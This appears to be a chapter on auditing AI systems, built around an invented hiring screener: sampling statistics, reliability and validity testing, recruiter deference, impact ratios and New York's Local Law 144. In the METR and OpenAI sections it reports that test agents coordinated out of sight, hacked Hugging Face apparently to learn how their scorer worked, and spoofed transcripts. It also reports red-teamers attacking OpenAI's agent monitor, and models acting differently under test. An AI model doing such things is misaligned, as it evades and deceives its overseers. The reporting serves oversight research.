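If changes to the screener's instructions don't need approval, the control has a design fault. Even a perfect record of approvals would then give little assurance, because someone could change how the screener scores applicants without approval.

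If the design is sound, the auditor tests whether people followed it. The auditor should draw the sample from the system that releases updates, not from the engineer's file of approvals, because that file lists only approved updates. For each sampled update, the auditor checks that an authorised person approved it, that the approval came before the release and that the test results were available by then. An approval dated two days after the release counts as a failure even if the update was harmless.

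Some controls are rarely triggered. For example, a safety committee with the power to stop a release may never have done so, either because every release was safe or because the committee approves everything. The minutes may show whether members asked difficult questions or ever delayed a release. The auditor could also give the committee a test case it should reject.

Automated controls are easier to test this way. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to get past the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Someone would need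 to repeat the attacks to confirm that the fixes work.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen release decisions and finds that the engineer properly approved every one. The control could still fail sometimes, because the sample might have missed the cases where it failed.

To find out how often it could fail, let *p* be the proportion of all releases in which the control fails, and let *n* be the number the auditor samples. Each sampled release has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean. If the cases are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

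(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After finding 60 clean release decisions, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the control fails in no more than about 3/60, or 5%, of releases. The exact equation gives 4.9%. If the vendor makes 1,000 small updates a year, up to about 50 could still be unapproved. To bring the bound down to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 clean cases.

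A single failure among the 60 would raise the bound to nearly 8%. An auditor who finds one should ask why it happened, because a forgotten signature and a deliberate bypass have very different implications.

The rule assumes that the auditor chose the cases at random and would have recognised a failure in any of them. If the vendor picked the 60 files, the calculation is invalid. The rule also assumes a very large number of releases. If the vendor made only 200 releases and the auditor sampled 60 of them, the upper bound falls to 8 unapproved releases, or 4%.

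A frontier developer may make only a dozen major releases a year. The auditor can check all 12 and know whether the control worked each time. But 12 clean cases are weak evidence about future releases, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. For rare decisions with serious consequences, the auditor has to rely more on the design of the control and the quality of the reasoning in each case.

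### A structured method from Carnegie Mellon

Auditors also need a way to decide which people to interview and which procedures to test. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a framework for this. They required it to cover both how a system was built and how well it works, include every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works in practice.

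The framework has four parts. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol contains questions for each group, including leaders, developers, deployers, users and the communities the system affects. The assessor uses a maturity matrix to compare the organisation's practices and the system's results with best practice, and a report template to set out the findings and recommended improvements.

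In the invented example, the responsibility matrix might show that the vendor expects the employer to monitor rejected applications for bias, while the employer expects the vendor to do it. An auditor who interviewed only the vendor's engineers could easily miss that gap.

The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the framework was usable in both organisations and could identify problems particular to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

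This is early evidence. The designers applied their own framework, and the experts judged how useful it seemed without using it on a system. Nobody compared it with another method, so the trials don't show whether it finds more problems than an experienced auditor would without it. Kim and colleagues also assume that better procedures lead to better systems, which they call widely accepted but did not test. They want larger studies that follow organisations over time.

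### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of its own models. This matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could make progress faster than people can monitor it. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

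METR interviewed about 15 employees and received what it called "unprecedented access to internal data". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measures of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

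METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4.

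METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up but called that judgement substantially uncertain. The benchmarks do not show whether progress has been as fast on messier work that is harder to grade.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material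 included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR reached no conclusion on that question. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

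Alongside the assessment, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

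The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could suggest to a reader that the true figure was well below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

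This comparison is the clearest example of what an outsider with access can add, because nobody with only the public report could have discovered that its wording was more reassuring than the private report's. The estimate of a doubling is harder for readers to assess, because they can examine the benchmark analysis but have to trust METR's judgement about the rest. METR could not complete the check of computing power once Anthropic withdrew it.

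### An inquiry at OpenAI after an incident

METR's other major investigation of 2026 followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to reconstruct what the agents did and why. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August.

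The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the software that scored their test worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so anyone who took the agents' transcripts at face value would have been misled by some of them.

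OpenAI requested the inquiry and set its limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research (2026), which published the same findings, gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before the company's later response. OpenAI covered the days before and after the attack in its own 37-page report, so outsiders depend mainly on the company for information about those days. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the investigators' conclusions, apart from those the investigators noted in the text.

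Outsiders with access to internal records could establish how many agents took part and how they cooperated, even though some transcripts were false. Their conclusions about motive are less certain, because they had to infer it from what the agents wrote and did. The inquiry focused on the agents' behaviour, so it provides much less evidence about whether managers should have noticed the attack sooner.

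A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators require this for AI incidents above a set severity. Such a law would stop companies from choosing which dates and questions investigators may examine. Investigators would still need reliable records, so the law would also have to require companies to preserve their logs as soon as they discover an incident and store them where neither the agents nor the staff involved can change them.

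## Checking reliability

A vendor can follow all its written procedures and still sell a screener that makes too many mistakes. An auditor has to test the screener to find out how often it is wrong, and that requires a more specific claim than "the screener is accurate."

### From a claim to a test

In the invented hiring example, the auditor would ask the vendor and the employer to settle five questions before testing starts.

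| Question | Possible answer for the invented screener |
|---|---|
| Which task? | Deciding whether an applicant meets the requirements in the job advertisement |
| Which people? | Everyone who applies for the employer's nursing jobs |
| Which error? | A qualified applicant scores below the cut-off for an interview |
| What rate? | Fewer than 1% of qualified applicants |
| Under which conditions? | The version, settings and cut-off that the employer uses, with CVs in any format its website accepts |

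These answers let the parties test whether the screener puts fewer than 1% of qualified nursing applicants below the employer's cut-off. The parties also need to set a limit on how many unqualified applicants it puts above the cut-off, because a screener that gave everyone a high score would never fail a qualified applicant but would be useless to the recruiters.

The auditor then needs to know the right answer for each test case. Past hiring decisions can't reliably supply it because recruiters make mistakes and have biases, so a screener that agrees with them may only be repeating their errors. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by creating CVs so that they knew in advance which candidate was better qualified. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write CVs that met exactly the stated requirements.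 They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Given two such CVs, a reliable screener should choose the better-qualified candidate.

Researchers tested nine models on pairs of CVs. When the CVs differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 chose correctly in 98% or 99% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. When they differed by one, it did so in 83% or 90%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 86% or 97% to 50% or 59%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current products may do better. But an auditor who tests only easy comparisons will still overstate a screener's accuracy. The researchers suspect that close calls are common when many people compete for one job.

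Most models erred mainly by failing to choose either candidate, and only a small share of their errors were choices of the weaker one. The harm from a failure to choose depends on what the software does next. If the hypothetical screener treats "no decision" as a low score, a qualified applicant still loses the interview.

### Where the test cases should come from

Constructed CVs have known correct answers, but they are tidier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues switched to anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the models' accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points. The auditor of the invented screener should therefore also draw a random sample of applications that the employer received. Two experienced recruiters could judge each one without seeing its score, and a third could settle disagreements.

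The developer should not have seen the test cases. Engineers who know them can adjust the product until it passes, perhaps unintentionally, and published test questions may be in a language model's training data. Castleman and colleagues generate new CVs from current job advertisements partly for this reason. The auditor should also keep the cases secret after the audit, or the developer could train the system on them before the next one.

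Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, which uses a fictional loan-approval system as its example, recommends running past cases through an AI system again to see whether the results are the same. Auditors call this reperformance. It can reveal a change that nobody recorded, but a system that makes the same mistake both times would pass. Compact therefore also suggests working out some results by hand and testing the system on new inputs.

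### How many tests are enough

Auditors can apply the rule of three to a screener's errors just as they do to missing approvals. If 300 random tests produce no failures, auditors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If two recruiters each spend five minutes on an application, reviewing 3,000 applications takes a combined 500 hours. The hypothetical claim concerns qualified applicants, so if only a quarter of applicants are qualified, the auditor has to review about 1,200 applications to find 300 usable cases.

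Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. A screener with a true error rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim, but it would get through 300 tests without an error only about 22% of the time. The auditor can allow for this by planning a larger sample, since one error in about 475 tests, or two in about 630, also supports a rate below 1%. The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the figures look good will overstate their confidence.

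*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Errors also accumulate when a system performs several steps in a row. Suppose the invented screener opens each file, extracts the text, checks the dates, compares the qualifications with the job and continues through to booking an interview, ten steps in all. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is

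0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

About 26 of every 100 applications would go wrong somewhere. For 99% of applications to get through all ten steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time, and showing this would take about 3,000 tests of each step without a failure. Testing the whole sequence takes much less work, since 300 complete runs without a failure support the same overall rate. It also means the auditor doesn't have to assume that the steps fail independently. If the same badly scanned CVs cause trouble at several steps, the failures overlap and more than 74% of applications will get through.

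### What an average hides

Suppose the auditor tests the screener on 1,000 qualified applicants and sorts the results by type of file.

| Type of CV | Applicants tested | Wrongly scored below the cut-off | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed document | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Scan of a paper document | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, although the screener fails about one in five qualified applicants who send a scan. Castleman and colleagues found a similar gap between occupations. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs for software engineering jobs but only 84% for nurse practitioners. A hospital that relied on the software engineering figure would get a worse screener than it expected.

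A random sample may contain too few members of a small group to reveal such a problem. Of 300 qualified applicants, about 30 would have sent scans. Even if the screener handled all 30 correctly, the error rate for scans could be as high as 10%. The auditor should decide in advance which groups the screener might handle badly, such as people with foreign qualifications or unusual careers, and test extra cases from each. Whether men and women are selected at different rates is a question of fairness, which needs its own criteria.

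### Getting it right every time

A system is hard to depend on if it handles the same case correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers, who work at Google, built 136 families of questions, each with an original and three close variants. The variants changed details such as names, word order or layout but tested the same skill at the same difficulty. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They published 112 of the 544 questions and kept the rest private to stop developers from training on them.

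Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The results were used to calculate how often a single answer was right, how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times, and how often it would get at least one of the 16 right.

| Model | Single answer right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
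| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lacked the ability to solve these tasks but often failed to use it consistently.

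This gap matters more to an auditor than a top score does. The hypothetical employer runs the screener only once on each application. If the screener misreads a CV, it doesn't help the applicant that the screener would have read it correctly on another attempt or with the dates in a different column.

The gap also helps the auditor decide how to test. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Repeating a question would seldom expose such an error, so the auditor needs a wide variety of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was more erratic. It would get 84% of questions right at least once in four attempts, but only 53% right all four times. One correct answer from such a model proves little, so the auditor should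 run each case several times.

Small differences in wording or layout also affected the results. When the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four, they usually failed only one. The screener's auditor could therefore submit the same CV in several layouts. Scanned CVs deserve particular attention, because misinterpreting images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

Reliability also depends on a model's settings. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families, but in only 74.3% when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering. A vendor can save money by choosing the lower setting, so the auditor has to test the setting that customers get.

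The percentages do not predict error rates in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The researchers also did not measure whether people would be right 16 times in a row. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 91% of the time on a single attempt.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A large, varied test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people base on it. A typing test has high construct validity for typing speed but very little for writing quality. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and that only about half of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

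Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that if two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Models' rankings on a bias benchmark should also be closer to their rankings on other bias benchmarks than to their rankings on reasoning tests.

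One widely used bias benchmark, BBQ, failed the second check when scored by accuracy. Models' rankings on it correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with new commercial models.

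The way researchers scored a benchmark also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept did.

These correlations give reason to suspect that a benchmark is invalid, but they don't prove it. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which can raise a model's scores on many tests at once.

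Suppose a vendor points out that the model underlying its CV screener scored well on a bias benchmark. The auditor should treat that as weak evidence, because the screener performs a different task. It is better to test the vendor's claim on both constructed pairs of CVs and real applications that recruiters have judged. If one version of the screener does better than another on the constructed pairs but worse on the real applications, the auditor should find out why before reporting either result.

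Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good result shows only how the system behaves under test conditions. The auditor needs evidence from real use before concluding that it behaves the same way in everyday work.

### Testing the recruiters as well

In the invented example, the screener's errors matter only to the extent that recruiters act on them. Yet Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% the full system.

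*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on how people use such advice. The researchers asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. The researchers assigned each participant one scenario without recommendations and three with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system but were simulated.

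Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference in exploratory analyses. The researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so following the advice was not an obvious mistake. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a biased screener can change whom people select, but weaker evidence that recruiters would accept a clearly unqualified candidate.

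*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and reported average confidence of 30. People who could consult the AI got 10% right, but their average confidence was 76.

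Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones raised the second group's accuracy to 17%, still well below the 33% that people without AI achieved under the same incentives. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a screener's score does. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. The study used film trivia, which is very different from hiring, and was not designed to measure whether AI advice helps or harms people overall.

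People do not always defer to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments that medical experts made with AI support. In 38 of them, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so experts gave way to wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it.

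Since the results vary so much with the task, the auditor should measure what happens at the employer. With the employer's agreement, the auditor could add test applications to the recruiters' usual queue and deliberately give some strong ones low scores. The recruiters would know that tests take place but not when, and no real applicant's score would change. The auditor would count how often recruiters spot the wrong scores, and how often they reject good candidates whom the screener scored correctly.

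The design of the software can affect both counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If the hypothetical recruiters can accept a score with one click but have to write a paragraph to override it, they will probably override fewer wrong scores.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 qualified applicants, the screener wrongly scores 30 below the cut-off. Recruiters reinstate ten of them but reject 25 others whom the screener had scored correctly. The screener's error rate is 3%, but the whole hiring process wrongly rejects 45 qualified applicants, or 4.5%. The auditor should report both figures, because the vendor can improve the screener but only the employer can change how its recruiters use the scores.

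## Checking fairness and other ethical claims

A hiring process can make few mistakes overall and still be unfair if most of the mistakes fall on one group of applicants. Checking for unfairness is harder than counting errors because people disagree about what fairness is.

### From principle to criterion

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI with seven requirements, including "diversity, non-discrimination, and fairness". Verma and colleagues describe these guidelines as groundwork for the EU AI Act. Neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies how big a gap between men and women in a hiring screener's results is too big.

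Suppose the invented vendor promises in its ethics policy that the screener "treats everyone fairly". Before anyone can test this, the auditor and the employer have to decide:

- whom to compare, such as men and women
- what to compare, such as the share of each group that advances to an interview
- how to compare it, such as by dividing the lower share by the higher
- which results count as a failure, such as anything below 0.80

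Each decision makes the promise easier to test but narrower. A comparison of men and women leaves out discrimination against disabled or older applicants. Counting who advances doesn't show whether those people were qualified. The limit turns a matter of degree into a pass or a fail, so 0.81 passes and 0.79 does not. The auditor should list these omissions in the report, because a reader who sees only "passed the fairness test" will probably assume that the vendor kept its whole promise.

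### The impact ratio

The most common measure of fairness in American hiring is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the invented employer.

| Group | Applied | Advanced to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 84 | 21% | 0.70 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline from 1978, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio is 0.70, and another 12 women would have had to advance for it to reach 0.80.

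The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and a low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. Federal support for enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without discriminatory intent. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, mentions a June 2026 federal memo arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. States can still set their own rules. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent.

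The 0.70 is a fact about these 1,000 applicants. To judge how the screener would treat similar applicants in future, the auditor needs a confidence interval, as with error rates. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/84 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600) ≈ 0.115

The 95% interval runs from 0.70 × e^(−1.96 × 0.115) to 0.70 × e^(1.96 × 0.115), or about 0.56 to 0.88. The whole interval is below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But it includes 0.80, so the auditor can't say with 95% confidence that the underlying ratio is below the guideline. The auditor would need about 2,900 applicants to say that, assuming the same selection rates and mix of men and women.

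More applicants would not reveal the cause of the gap. Suppose the employer was hiring for two kinds of job.

| Job | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Selection rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 150 of 300 | 55 of 110 | 50% |
| Office staff | 30 of 300 | 29 of 290 | 10% |
| Both jobs | 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 30% for men, 21% for women |

The ratio is 1.00 for each job, but the overall ratio is 0.70 because most of the women applied for the jobs that were harder to get. An overall ratio close to 1 can also hide a large gap in one job. The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job and look for a cause before deciding whether the screener is unfair.

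### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

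The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to keep using a screener with a ratio of 0.30 as long as the employer published the figure, although doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

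If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer's cut-off is much higher. Like a comparison of average scores, this can miss a gap between groups among the highest scores. If men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 12 for men and 10 for women, the published ratio would be 1.00. But an employer that interviewed only applicants who scored above 70 would invite 4.8% of the men and 2.3% of the women, a ratio of 0.48.

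The rules do not require confidence intervals either. In the city's example of a scoring audit, one of the two groups tied for the highest rate has four people, three of whom scored above the median. One or two more applicants could change every other group's ratio.

The rules also don't specify what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it. The hypothetical auditor could therefore comply by testing the screener's scores without checking whom the recruiters invited.

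### How few employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether employers were obeying the law a few months after enforcement began. They asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The checked results were 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

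The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

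Several choices in the design of the law made the duty easy to avoid:

1. **Employers decide whether the law covers them.** The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The invented employer could escape by giving the score and the applicant's experience equal weight, and nobody outside could check whether recruiters really did so.
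2. **The law binds employers but not vendors.** The employer has to obtain the audit, though the vendor usually holds the data and controls access to the software.
3. **There is no public register.** Each employer posts its own audit on its own website, so nobody has a list on which a missing audit would stand out.
4. **Publishing can be riskier than staying silent.** The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Even at $1,500 every day, it comes to about $547,500 a year, and a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.
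5. **The city relied on complaints.** Applicants seldom know that software scored them, so they have little reason to complain.

The fourth choice may explain why the published results looked so good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.80. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that threshold. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues knew of an employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.80 from its website, but they could not establish why.

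### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The results were less favourable in this larger collection, with at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. Some low ratios will occur by chance, so this doesn't mean that half of the tools were biased. The city's example of a selection audit contains 23 ratios, many for small groups, and the auditor compares each group with whichever did best.

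Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose the invented example had another 100 applicants who had not stated their sex, and all of them were women. The women's ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.56 if none of them advanced, and rise to 1.23 if all of them did. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations and found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

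An employer may also rely on an audit of other companies' data if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor its own records. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats people.

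### Enforcement, and the position in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for enforcement and had not received many complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the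 department, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department made little use of the city's own technology office when judging whether the law covered a tool.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in 2026 it got a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn. These changes make inspections more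 likely, but the definition still lets employers decide whether they are covered.

Connecticut's law borrows from New York's but doesn't require an audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people when an automated decision tool plays a substantial part in a decision about them. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to publish anything.

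### Why fairness measures conflict

Stricter enforcement would not settle which measure of fairness to use. The best-known dispute over this is about COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica investigated in 2016. ProPublica found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for both races. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white went on to reoffend.

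Both sides had their figures right. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both measures when the groups' reoffending rates, called base rates, differ. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
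| Share of those labelled who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of reoffenders the tool labels | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
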